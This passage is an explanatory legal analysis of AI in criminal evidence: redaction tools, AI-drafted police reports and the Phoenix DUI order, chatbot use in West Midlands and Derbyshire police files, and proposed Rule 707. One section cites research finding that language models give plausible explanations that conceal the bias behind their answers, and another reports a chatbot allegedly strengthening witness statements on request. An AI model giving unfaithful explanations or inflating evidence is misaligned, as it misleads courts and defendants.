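Rule 106 covers statements, so it is a poor fit for much of what face-blurring software does. If the software silences the words "I was only holding my phone", the defence can invoke the rule. If it blurs the phone, no statement is missing, and the defence would have to argue under Rule 1003 that using the copy in place of the original is unfair, or under Rule 403 that the copy misleads. The defence could also ask to play the original and show the judge the exact frames in which the blur covers the phone.

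Redaction can also reveal what it should hide. In *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), two men stood trial together, and a detective read out one man's confession, saying "deleted" or "deletion" wherever the other's name appeared. The Supreme Court held that such obvious gaps pointed to the other defendant and violated his right to confront the witness against him. In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the Court allowed a confession that replaced the name with "the other person".

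The *Gray* ruling conflicts with SWGDE's advice on sound. SWGDE wants a distinct tone so that listeners know someone has removed a word, but in a joint trial that tone may do the same harm as the word "deleted". A detective giving evidence can say "the other person" instead, but adding those words to the recording would create speech that nobody uttered. Prosecutors may have to cut the passage or have a witness give the statement in neutral words. A tool that covers every name with a tone can't identify which names belong to co-defendants and need different treatment.

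English courts readily accept copies. In *Kajala v Noble* (1982), the High Court accepted a video copy of a BBC news film while the BBC kept the original. Section 133 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 allows a recorded statement to be proved with a copy of the "material part" of the recording, authenticated in any way the court approves. If a mask made the copy unfair, the defence could ask the judge to exclude it under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

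None of these rulings was about AI redaction. People chose the cuts in the American cases, and the dispute in *Kajala* was about using a copy at all. A trial judge may have ruled on an automatic blur without publishing an opinion, but such disputes are probably rare because, if the police have kept the original, the judge can let the jury watch it and release only the redacted copy to the public. That doesn't work if the defendant must not see a witness's face. Someone else, such as the judge, then has to compare the two versions.

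## AI-drafted police reports: the Arizona drunk-driving ruling

Police also use language models to draft reports from body-camera audio. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), a Phoenix court released a drunk-driving suspect because the official hearing the case could not tell what AI had contributed to the arrest report.

### From the recording to the signed report

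The best-known product for drafting police reports with AI is Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon. The Arizona trooper used software from Truleo, which StateScoop, a government technology news site, lists as a competitor. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, most of whom work for Axon, explain the company's system in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025).

After the officer uploads the video, a speech-recognition program transcribes its audio. The officer also enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge, but the system leaves these details out of the drafting to keep the model from drawing conclusions about the suspect. The model writes a narrative from the transcript and inserts a marker reading INSERT wherever a needed detail is missing from the transcript. The officer has to edit every marker and sign with a full name before submitting the report.

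Errors can enter at each stage. Speech recognition may get words wrong, especially over noise. Molloy, Miller and colleagues tested three speech recognition programs on 25,893 Baltimore police radio recordings that people had already transcribed (*Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, 2026). They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The best program averaged 0.48, or almost one error for every two words. It often dropped the numbers in police radio codes and the word "adam", which officers say for the letter A.

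A typical traffic stop should produce a far better transcript than a burst of radio traffic. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), a study of body-camera footage, reports good results for routine stops, but repeated phrases and missed details in transcripts of chaotic scenes. Kulkarni and colleagues add that when several people talk at once, the program may credit one speaker's words to another. That error would matter a great deal if, for example, a driver and a passenger were standing beside a bag of drugs and one of them said "it's mine".

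The microphone also picks up sounds unrelated to the incident. The technology blog Techdirt recounted in January 2026 that a draft report in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog. A police sergeant explained that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background.

The frog did no harm because it was an obvious mistake. The transcript may have been perfect, since the recording included the film's dialogue, but the model had no way to distinguish that dialogue from the speech of people at the scene. If the film had been a police drama, the same mistake might have added a threat or a gun to the report, and an officer skimming the draft could easily have missed it.

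Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One and dropped it. They found that the drafts often left out what officers had seen, and officers had to add it themselves, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*.

Finally, the model chooses the words. If an officer shouts "Keep your hand out of your jacket!", the draft might read "The driver reached into his jacket." The driver may have done so, or the officer may have shouted as a precaution. The sentence looks like any other in a police report, and it has no INSERT marker because the model leaves those where it lacks information, and here it wrote a complete sentence.

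### The order

Shortly after midnight on 29 October 2026, a state trooper arrested a driver on Interstate 10 in Phoenix. The trooper reported that the man was driving 100 miles an hour, had drifted onto the median shoulder, had alcohol on his breath and open containers in the car, and showed "six out of six" cues of intoxication in sobriety tests. According to a note at the end of the trooper's statement, Truleo AI had helped generate the report, and "all facts and statements are based solely on the officer's account" (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

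US police can often arrest someone without a warrant, but a court must then decide promptly, usually within 48 hours, whether there was probable cause. The court normally relies on the officer's written statement, and nobody cross-examines the officer.

Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether a generative AI had written some or all of the factual allegations. He wrote that AI might have produced parts such as the officer's observations and even the signature. He could not determine probable cause, so he released the suspect.

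Fenzel did not find that anything in the report was false, and he left prosecutors free to bring the case back. He was deciding whether to release the suspect, long before any trial, and his order binds no other court. Henderson reports that the suspect later missed a hearing on 12 November.

The order is open to criticism. Officers' statements have long included words the officer did not write, such as stock phrases and paragraphs from colleagues. Courts accept these statements because the officer vouches for the contents, and the Supreme Court allows hearsay to support probable cause. By that standard, the trooper's assurance should probably have been enough.

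The note's assurance that all the facts came from the officer's account was hard to reconcile with how these tools usually work. If the model wrote from camera audio, the note was wrong, because some of the facts came from a transcript, but it could be true if the trooper dictated an account and the model tidied it. The trooper did not explain which had happened.

The six cues are the full score on the standard eye test, in which an officer moves a pen or finger from side to side and watches for jerks in the suspect's eyes. A microphone would record the officer's instructions but not the suspect's eye movements. Unless the trooper said the score aloud or typed it in, the model may have supplied a number that is common in such reports.

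A lawyer for the trooper's department told ABC News that its policy makes the trooper the author of the report and requires the draft to be checked against the camera footage, then reviewed by a supervisor. Nothing in the trooper's note showed that either step had taken place. A phone call to the trooper might have settled whether they had, and a fuller sworn statement still could if prosecutors refile.

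The order also gives officers a reason not to disclose that they used AI. The court would probably have accepted the statement from a trooper who had used the same software without mentioning it.

Fenzel does not reject AI-drafted reports outright. On 12 November, police in Gilbert, a suburb of Phoenix, arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance, and the officer disclosed using Draft One. Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that Fenzel found probable cause for the misdemeanour charges but not for felony assault, because the officer's own narrative described no specific threat and no movement towards the alleged victim. Fenzel gave the report limited weight because he knew too little about how much of it AI had written.

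Grigg (2026) revealed in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the county's prosecutors had emailed police agencies a model disclosure two days before that arrest. Officers would state that they had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that all the facts came from their own investigation. The prosecutors admitted they did not yet know exactly what judges wanted.

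Like the trooper's wording, this is an assurance that nobody can check. It would also be untrue of a report generated with Draft One, which writes the whole first narrative and so does much more than tidy grammar. An officer who signed it under such a report would give the defence an easy way to challenge the report.

### Studies of Draft One

Axon's main selling point is saving time. Kulkarni and colleagues write that users claimed to save 21.93 minutes a report, or about 42 per cent of the usual writing time. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, estimated a saving of nearly 70 per cent, according to TechBriefly.

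*No Man's Hand* (2024), by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, describes a preregistered randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, that used time stamps to compare how long officers took to write reports with and without Draft One. Geary and colleagues, summarising the trial, say that the software did not significantly reduce writing time. Officers lost time removing irrelevant material, correcting mistakes and adding facts the software had missed.

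Many officers still thought that Draft One sped up their report writing, according to Techdirt. Manchester stopped using it in 2024.

The time saved depends partly on how carefully officers check the drafts. Axon's users claimed to save 22 minutes, which is less than it takes to watch half an hour of footage, so a trooper who followed Arizona's rule and checked the draft against the video would often lose time. When a department reports a large time saving, a defence lawyer can reasonably ask how much checking its officers do.

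To test quality, Axon had 24 experts score 113 pairs of reports, each with one report written with the system and one without. The experts did not know which was which. Reports written with the system scored significantly higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The experts did not score accuracy.

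Adams and colleagues (2026) had 92 police supervisors rate 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with AI. The supervisors, who averaged 21.8 years' experience of approving reports, gave 354 ratings without knowing which reports involved AI. They rated the AI reports about the same as the others overall, but significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated effect on accuracy would move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

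This is weaker evidence than it looks. The supervisors scored six qualities, and if the tool made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below the usual 0.05 cut-off about a quarter of the time. The AI reports scored lower on all six, which the researchers count as further evidence, but the same people gave all the scores, so the six results are not independent. The scores also show how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers who had not been at the scene.

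In a 2026 post, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, argued that experienced managers are not fooled by AI's authoritative style. Yet the same supervisors could not tell AI reports from ordinary ones better than chance, and they approved both at the same rate, about 22 per cent. If the AI reports really are less accurate, the supervisors' review did not filter them out. Both the Arizona and the Gilbert police rely on supervisor review as a safeguard.

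A more useful test for a court would compare each sentence of a report with the video. Testers could list the facts in a sample of recordings, then count the false statements and omissions in the AI draft, in the signed version of that draft, and in reports that officers wrote unaided. The signed version matters most, because a poor first draft may be tolerable if officers catch nine out of ten of its errors.

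### Axon and its critics

The ACLU (2024) warned in a December white paper that language models invent facts, that transcript errors may compound this, and that officers will not always review drafts carefully. It also raised concerns about officers' memories and about transparency, and concluded that police should not use the technology. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), written for district attorneys, objects that Axon calls its products rigorously tested although no independent party has evaluated them.

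Prosecutors in King County, Washington, decided in September 2024 not to accept AI-drafted reports, TechBriefly reports. Earlier that year, they had persuaded the judge in *Puloka* to exclude the defence's AI-enhanced video.

Axon answers that the officer remains the author. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, told reporters that prosecutors "never want to get an officer on the stand" who blames the AI for the report (Fortune, 2024). The company points to the INSERT markers and the signature, which make it harder to file a draft unread. However, an officer can fill in every marker and still overlook a wrong verb.

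The sharpest dispute is over the drafts. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that Draft One did not save them, so once an officer had finished a report, the only record of which parts the AI had written was the officer's memory. If the officer had generated the report several times, nobody could tell whether the software had interpreted the audio differently each time. Axon promotes its audit log as the answer, but EFF found that the examples it obtained revealed little about how officers had used the tool.

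Axon also argued that an officer using a word processor does not have to save every draft. EFF replied that a word-processor draft records one person's thinking, but Draft One involves two parties, so the version Axon sends and the version the officer edits are separate records.

EFF has the stronger argument. An AI draft is more like an agent's rough interview notes, which a federal appeals court told the FBI to preserve in *United States v. Harris* (1976), than like a draft in a word processor. Storing a few pages of text also costs almost nothing compared with storing the video.

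Some departments edit reports in ways that even a good log would miss. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically copy the draft into a Word document, edit it there and then transfer it to the records system, a police spokesman told Westword. Axon's software cannot record changes officers make in another program.

English police may have less choice, because the law already obliges them to keep relevant material. In its account of trialling a tool called ADA, quoted in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), Hertfordshire Constabulary noted a need to disclose every version of the transcript and statement. The paper adds that a long series of versions might suggest that police had influenced the witness's account. The defence therefore has good reason to see every version.

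### What California and Utah require

California's SB 524 is the more demanding of the two laws. Under California *Penal Code section 13663*, an AI-assisted report must name every AI program used and state, on each page or in the body, that officers wrote it "either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true and correct. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the section, the agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings were used.

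The Utah Legislature's SB 180 requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI. Reports must carry a disclaimer, and the author must certify that they have read and reviewed the report for accuracy. The provisions now appear in the Utah Code's *Use of generative artificial intelligence by law enforcement* (2026). Utah does not require agencies to keep the draft. SB 205, a 2026 bill to amend the section, deals with posting policies online and leaves the disclaimer and certification in place.

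| Wording or law | What the court gets besides the signed report | Would it show which allegations AI wrote? |
|---|---|---|
| The Arizona trooper's note | The name of the tool and an assurance about the facts | No |
| The Maricopa prosecutors' model disclosure | An assurance that AI only helped with the writing | Only if the court trusts the officer |
| Utah | A disclaimer and a certificate of review | No |
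| California | The name of the tool, a signature, and on request a saved first draft and a log | Mostly, if someone compares the draft with the report |

The disclosure sentence California requires would have helped Fenzel even less than the trooper's note, because "fully or in part" covers anything from a corrected comma to a whole narrative. The saved draft could have helped, because a prosecutor could have compared it with the signed report and marked what the trooper changed or added. But the law doesn't require anyone to do this before a first hearing, and a commissioner with a long list of cases will rarely have time to ask.

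The comparison shows where the words came from but not whether they are accurate, since the trooper may have typed something false and the model may have faithfully repeated what the trooper said on camera. To check a fact, someone has to trace it to a moment in the recording or to the officer's own observation. California's minimum audit trail identifies the recording, but not the transcript, the prompt or the version of the model.

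The California Penal Code defines a first draft as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence", which leaves another gap. An officer who disliked the first version and generated two more could argue that the agency only has to keep the first, even if the signed report came from the third. Agencies would do better to keep every version.

### How the report reaches a trial

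Police reports have most of their influence before trial, when the rules of evidence largely don't apply. Federal Rule 1101 exempts warrants, preliminary hearings and bail decisions. Andrew Ferguson's law review article *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* points out that misdemeanours and minor felonies get little further investigation, so the officer's account directly affects the charge, detention and plea bargaining. A defendant who pleads guilty may never see the video. In a California Senate press release supporting SB 524, the head of a public defenders' association said police narratives too often become "the default truth".

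At trial, prosecutors usually can't show the jury the report itself because it is hearsay. Rule 803(8) admits many official records, but in criminal cases it excludes police officers' observations, so the officer has to testify. But officers often testify months or years later and typically rely on their reports for the details, as the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains.

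Suppose the officer who shouted about the jacket rereads the report before the trial, eighteen months later, and then tells the jury that the driver reached into his jacket. This now feels like personal knowledge to the officer, so Rule 602 doesn't obviously exclude that testimony. The proposed federal Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence probably wouldn't apply either, because prosecutors would not be offering the software's output.

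An officer could write or dictate a short account before seeing the AI draft, and the agency could save it with a timestamp. The jury could then learn what the officer remembered that night, so the ACLU goes too far when it calls the contamination of officers' memories by AI drafts "not even theoretically solvable". The officer would have to write part of the report twice, though, which would use up much of whatever time the software saves.

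If the officer no longer remembers the stop, the prosecutor may try to read the report aloud under Rule 803(5). Testimony such as "I always check my drafts" would be weak evidence that a sentence the model wrote reflects what the officer knew. A judge could admit the passages the officer typed and exclude the rest, but only if someone has kept the draft.

A defence lawyer who has the AI draft can ask whether the officer wrote the words "reached into his jacket", whether the video shows the driver's hand, and what the officer changed before signing. Under California law, the draft is not the officer's statement, so the lawyer can't use it to argue that the officer has changed their account. The lawyer can still ask why the officer left those words in. Without the draft, the lawyer can compare the report only with the video, which may show nothing useful if the camera was pointing at the car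 door.

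## Chatbots in English case files: the Derbyshire and West Midlands cases

The two English cases that have caused the most trouble involve general-purpose chatbots rather than products built to write police reports, such as Draft One and Truleo. West Midlands Police included a football match that never took place in an official document, and its chief constable apologised. In Derbyshire, a detective is under criminal investigation over unproven claims that AI helped to create evidence.

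### The match that never took place

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police prepared material on a proposed ban on supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, which was due to play at Aston Villa that November. The force used an account of disorder at an earlier match that Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, had invented. The invented match was between Maccabi and West Ham, although Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) gives it as Maccabi and Villa.

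Checking a fixture list would have quickly exposed the error, but finding its source took much longer. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force had found the match through an ordinary web search, then wrote to them in January 2026 to apologise and say that Copilot had produced it. The affair contributed to his early retirement that month, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026).

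The West Midlands material informed a decision about crowd safety, not a trial, so no judge applied the rules of evidence to it. But if a chief constable can be wrong about where a sentence in his own force's file came from, a defence lawyer who sees only the finished document is unlikely to find out.

### What is known about Derbyshire

Two investigations are under way, and they seem to concern different officers. Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*, a brief news digest, describes them as separate incidents.

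| | Criminal investigation | Misconduct investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Derbyshire Police | The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog |
| What the officer allegedly did | Used AI to create evidential material in several cases | Used Copilot to make policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions, and typed in sensitive case information |
| What has happened to the officer | Removed from frontline duties | Received a gross misconduct notice |
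| Latest known position | No charges as of late August 2026 | No finding as of late October 2026 |

The force has confirmed only the outline of the criminal case. It suspects an officer of perverting the course of justice. That offence requires intent, so carelessness with a chatbot would not be enough. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) says it is in touch with defence lawyers and the courts about cases that may be affected. TechRadar's opinion piece of 12 November, *AI misuse in policing is a warning for any organization*, still referred to an investigation into alleged misuse.

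Unnamed people claim that the detective told a chatbot to make victim impact statements as powerful as possible and to produce case summaries likely to lead to a charge, according to Irish Legal News' *England*. One of them spoke of "good-sounding words" used to reach results that the officer believed were justified. AI Brief's *UK rape convictions reviewed after detective allegedly used AI chatbot for paperwork* (2026) traces the claims about the prompts to one person who spoke to the Financial Times. Several rape convictions are under review, but the CPS has not said how many.

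If the claims are true, the chatbot did what the detective asked. This is a different problem from the invented match, and testing the software for accuracy would not catch it. Suppose a witness says, "I think he had hold of my arm", and an officer asks for a stronger version. "He gripped my arm" removes the witness's doubt and adds force without inventing an event.

The two kinds of document in the reports would not normally help a jury decide guilt. Judges consider a victim's statement about the effects of a crime when sentencing, and prosecutors use a case summary when deciding on the charge. The convictions might therefore stand even if the detective did everything alleged. But the force's phrase "evidential material" may cover other material too. The detective may also have testified in some of the trials, and a jury that knew of the conduct might have believed less of what it heard.

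The misconduct case concerns a senior Derbyshire detective's alleged use of Microsoft Copilot to make decisions. According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), Derbyshire Police approved Copilot in May 2025 for jobs such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. The force referred the detective to the IOPC on 23 June 2026, and the watchdog began its inquiry in August. It will examine the detective's use of Copilot from May 2025 to June 2026.

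Senior investigators keep a record of their decisions and reasons, and defence lawyers can search it for flaws. A lawyer might ask, for example, why the police dropped another suspect after two days. If a chatbot wrote the reasons, the record may contain a better argument than the detective had at the time, and cross-examination would then test that argument instead of the detective's actual reasoning.

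### What forces have been told to stop

In early June 2026, shortly before the Derbyshire investigation became public, Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, told the Financial Times that he had stopped some forces from introducing AI tools. "We need to slow it down a bit," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*. That article describes an order to forces across England and Wales, but the events it reports amount to a narrower intervention by Murray, after several forces had begun using commercial tools for court statements and other criminal justice work without a full assessment.

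*Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*, a post by the compliance training company VinciWorks, gives the most specific account of the work affected. It lists turning officer interviews into court statements and preparing documents related to disclosure. Chief constables, not PoliceAI, command the forces, so the pause probably depends more on cooperation than on legal power. Evidence that a force prepared despite the pause would not automatically be inadmissible.

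The pause was still in place in late August, and there has been no report of its end since. By then, College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) had announced a ten-minute online course which teaches that Copilot must not be used to "create, review, edit or generate" evidential material unless the force has specifically approved it. The rule is stricter than a ban on drafting, because it also stops an officer from asking Copilot to check the grammar of a witness statement. It doesn't mention other chatbots.

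Neither the pause nor the course mentions redaction tools, and the pause almost certainly does not apply to them. Murray still favoured using AI to analyse CCTV and sort large amounts of digital evidence, and the government was promoting automatic redaction when it launched PoliceAI that same week. A dedicated redaction tool also hides text instead of writing it. But an officer who asked Copilot to remove the names from a witness statement would be editing evidential material. This is riskier than using a dedicated tool, because a chatbot typically writes out the whole statement again and may change sentences that contain no names.

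The pause interrupted a good deal of AI use and development. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) counts 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across the criminal justice system, including some that draft witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that AI-written statements in one pilot were harder to read than the average officer's, and that the software invented content during the first phase. The developers were working on a second version.

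PoliceAI is also building its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. Murray wants technology in criminal justice to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". Juries apply that standard to a whole case, and it includes no error rate for developers to aim for. A usable standard would specify how many false or missing facts are tolerable in, say, a hundred statements, and who counts them.

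Rules about checking may not be enough either. Murray said that every force has a policy telling officers to check everything Copilot produces, and Derbyshire's approval came with conditions. Daily News reported that a member of police staff in Gloucestershire recently lost their job for repeatedly getting around security restrictions to use chatbots for police work.

### Why a chatbot cannot supply its own audit trail

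If an officer doubts a sentence in a chatbot's answer and asks where it came from, the reply may give a useful hint about where to look. But the chatbot does not consult a log of the steps that produced the answer. A language model writes piece by piece, each time predicting what should come next from the text so far, and it writes its explanation the same way, with its earlier answer now part of that text. A model that has invented a match can therefore also invent a newspaper report of it.

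A model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, planted biases in multiple-choice questions, such as by making "A" the right answer in every worked example. The models became more likely to choose the answer the bias favoured, and gave plausible reasons for it. Only one of 426 explanations supporting such answers mentioned the bias. Those models are now old, and newer ones may give more faithful explanations, but a court would need evidence of that before treating an explanation as a record of how the model reached its answer.

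A proper log comes from the software around the model, which can save each prompt and reply, any web pages it fetched, and the time. Microsoft's business version of Copilot can keep prompts and replies, depending on how the customer sets it up. The IOPC's plan to examine thirteen months of Copilot use suggests that at least some of these records exist. If an officer uses a free chatbot on a personal phone, the force may have no record of the exchange.

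If a witness said "I think he had hold of my arm" but the signed statement reads "He gripped my arm", a reviewer would need several records to work out how the wording changed.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The interview recording | What the witness actually said |
| Every prompt, with any attached files | Whether the officer asked for a neutral summary or a stronger case |
| Every output, including rejected ones | Whether the first draft kept "I think" and a later one dropped it |
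| The tool, model version, settings and time | Which system to test for the same fault |
| The officer's edits | Whether a person or the model chose "gripped" |
| Notes of the checks against the recording | Whether anyone noticed the change and asked the witness about it |

With only the recording and the signed statement, the reviewer could see that the wording had changed but not why. The witness might have asked for the change after reading the draft. Running the prompt again wouldn't show the reason either, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt and the company may have replaced the model since.

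The last row is the most important and the easiest to skip. Simon Thorne, the computing lecturer who wrote Police Professional's August article, points out that checking that an output seems reasonable is a much weaker safeguard than comparing it with the underlying evidence.

### Exclusion for unfairness

If the defence learns that a chatbot drafted part of the prosecution's evidence, its main way to keep that evidence out is section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A judge may refuse prosecution evidence if, in all the circumstances, including how the police obtained it, admitting it would have "such an adverse effect on the fairness of the proceedings" that the court ought not to admit it. The section does not apply to evidence that the defence offers, so an English judge could not have used it to exclude a video like Puloka's.

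Courts use section 78 to protect the trial, not to punish the police. In *R v Mason* (1988), officers falsely told a suspect and his solicitor that they had found the suspect's fingerprint at the scene of an arson, and he confessed. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the judge should have excluded the confession. Breaking a rule is not enough by itself to exclude evidence. In *R v Walsh* (1990), the court looked for "significant and substantial" breaches, and even then asked whether admitting the evidence would be unfair. A court would probably admit evidence from an officer who used Copilot against College of Policing advice but checked every line against a recording.

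The question may never arise for witness statements. The prosecution can normally read out a written statement in place of live testimony only if the defence does not object. If it does object, the witness comes to court, and the defence can ask who wrote "gripped". A judge is unlikely to stop a witness from testifying because a chatbot polished their statement, when the jury can hear the witness and the lawyers can question them about the recording.

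Section 78 matters more if the witness has died and the prosecution wants to rely on the written statement. If the force has also lost the recording and the prompts, the defence cannot question the witness or check how the statement was drafted, and a judge would have good reason to exclude it. The same reasoning applies to a blurred or sharpened video if the original is gone.

The section can't help people whose trials are over, such as those whose convictions are under review in Derbyshire. On appeal, the court must decide whether the conviction is "unsafe". The Court of Appeal has quashed convictions because police officers were later discredited in other cases, as in *R v Edwards* (1991), which involved the West Midlands Serious Crime Squad, a unit accused of inventing confessions. Much would depend on what the jury relied on. A rape complainant's main evidence is often a recorded interview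 played in court, and a chatbot's summary for prosecutors would not have altered that recording.

### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is some evidence that it wasn't. Section 69 of the 1984 Act used to require the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999 after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose.

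The Post Office scandal showed the danger of the presumption. Hundreds of people who ran local post offices were convicted of offences such as theft and false accounting, largely because Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed money missing. Horizon had faults that could produce false shortfalls. A defendant who suspected this had to find evidence of it, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the software, held the records that might have shown a fault. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

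The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. The ministry suggested separating evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. This would put a police force's original footage in a different category from any copy that AI had blurred or sharpened. At the end of 2025 the presumption was unchanged, and the ministry had not announced a replacement.

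The presumption does little to help a party relying on a chatbot. Accounting software that works properly produces correct totals, but a language model can work exactly as designed and still describe a match that never took place. Presuming that Copilot was in good order therefore doesn't help a court decide whether the match happened. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if the accuracy of a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate. To use a chatbot's summary of an interview, the prosecution would have to prove what the witness said, and the best proof of that is the recording.

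Redaction tools are a harder case. They make errors even when nothing is broken, as Bedfordshire's score of 92 per cent implies, so a presumption that the software hid only what it should cannot settle whether a particular redaction was needed. A prosecutor might still rely on that presumption, leaving the defence to find evidence of a mistake in a document whose relevant lines are blacked out.

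## Proposed federal Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, does not clearly apply when an officer who only ran a program presents its output to the jury. As an extreme example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

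Proposed Rule 707 would hold some machine-generated evidence to the same standard as a human expert's testimony. The version published in August 2025 has two sentences. The first requires "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if that rule would apply to a witness who testified to the same thing. The second exempts "simple scientific instruments", such as electric scales.

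A judge applying the rule would have to imagine a person giving the machine's answer as testimony. A person who testified that two blurred faces matched would normally need to be an expert, so face-matching software would have to meet the rule's test. Reading the time off a clock takes no expertise, so a clock's reading would not have to meet it.

### How the proposal stalled

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers, has been studying AI since October 2023. A new rule also needs the approval of a second committee (the Standing Committee), the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can then block it. The public could comment on Rule 707 from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. Judge Jesse Furman, the Advisory Committee's chair, describes the response as mixed in his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Of 59 comments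 received by the deadline, three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

On 7 May 2026 the committee settled on a substantially different draft:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, and borrows a definition from a 2020 statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set.
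- It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies, only "in exceptional circumstances".
- It requires reasonable notice to the other side.
- It drops the exemption for simple instruments, and instead exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

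The advisory committee agreed that a text this different would need a new round of public comment, but it did not ask for one. Instead, it chose to present the draft to technology experts and practising lawyers at a conference in the autumn. The Standing Committee received Rule 707 in June for information only, so the advisory committee alone decided to study it further.

The conference was due on 15 October. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that AI fakes are difficult to detect, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* was reporting that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and disagreement over how to define AI.

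The draft has been shelved but not formally withdrawn, and the committee could still return to it. Even before the autumn, the earliest Rule 707 could take effect was December 2029, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*.

### The arguments over the rule

The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the May meeting that the problem of parties offering AI output without an expert was still anticipated, not actual. If it arose, she said, judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how lawyers present evidence. She also worried about the many technologies now common in court that combine AI with other software.

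Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool police use to copy phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if someone feeds it into an AI tool that infers who is working with whom, the result is an opinion, and somebody should have to show that it is sound. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge today could admit that opinion through an ordinary witness without review under Rule 702.

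The committee's own papers give the Justice Department more support than it might expect. A memorandum for the May meeting, in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), discusses three recent cases:

- In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a woman posted herself an Apple AirTag and tracked it to the defendant's home. An appeals court accepted this evidence although she couldn't explain how the device worked. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, calls this "exactly the kind of case" that can happen without a rule. But an AirTag is a tracking device, and the May draft, which covers only AI, probably would not reach it.
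- In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages that AI may have helped to organise. The judge kept them out until someone could show that they were accurate. Capra thinks the judge may have mistaken a reliability problem for an authentication problem, but the existing rules did stop the evidence.
- In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued over an arrest that followed a false face-recognition match. Nobody had offered the match to a jury.

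None of the three shows an AI program's conclusion reaching a federal jury unchecked. Still, the defenders are probably right about the timing. When nobody objects at trial, as with the enhanced video in Florida, there is no court opinion to find, and a rule proposed only after the problem is obvious would arrive about three years late.

Other opponents think the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy group that promotes free enterprise, applauded the goal but argued that the text would encourage unreliable evidence. A party whose expert would do badly under cross-examination could satisfy the judge with documents and show the jury only the machine's output, without calling the expert.

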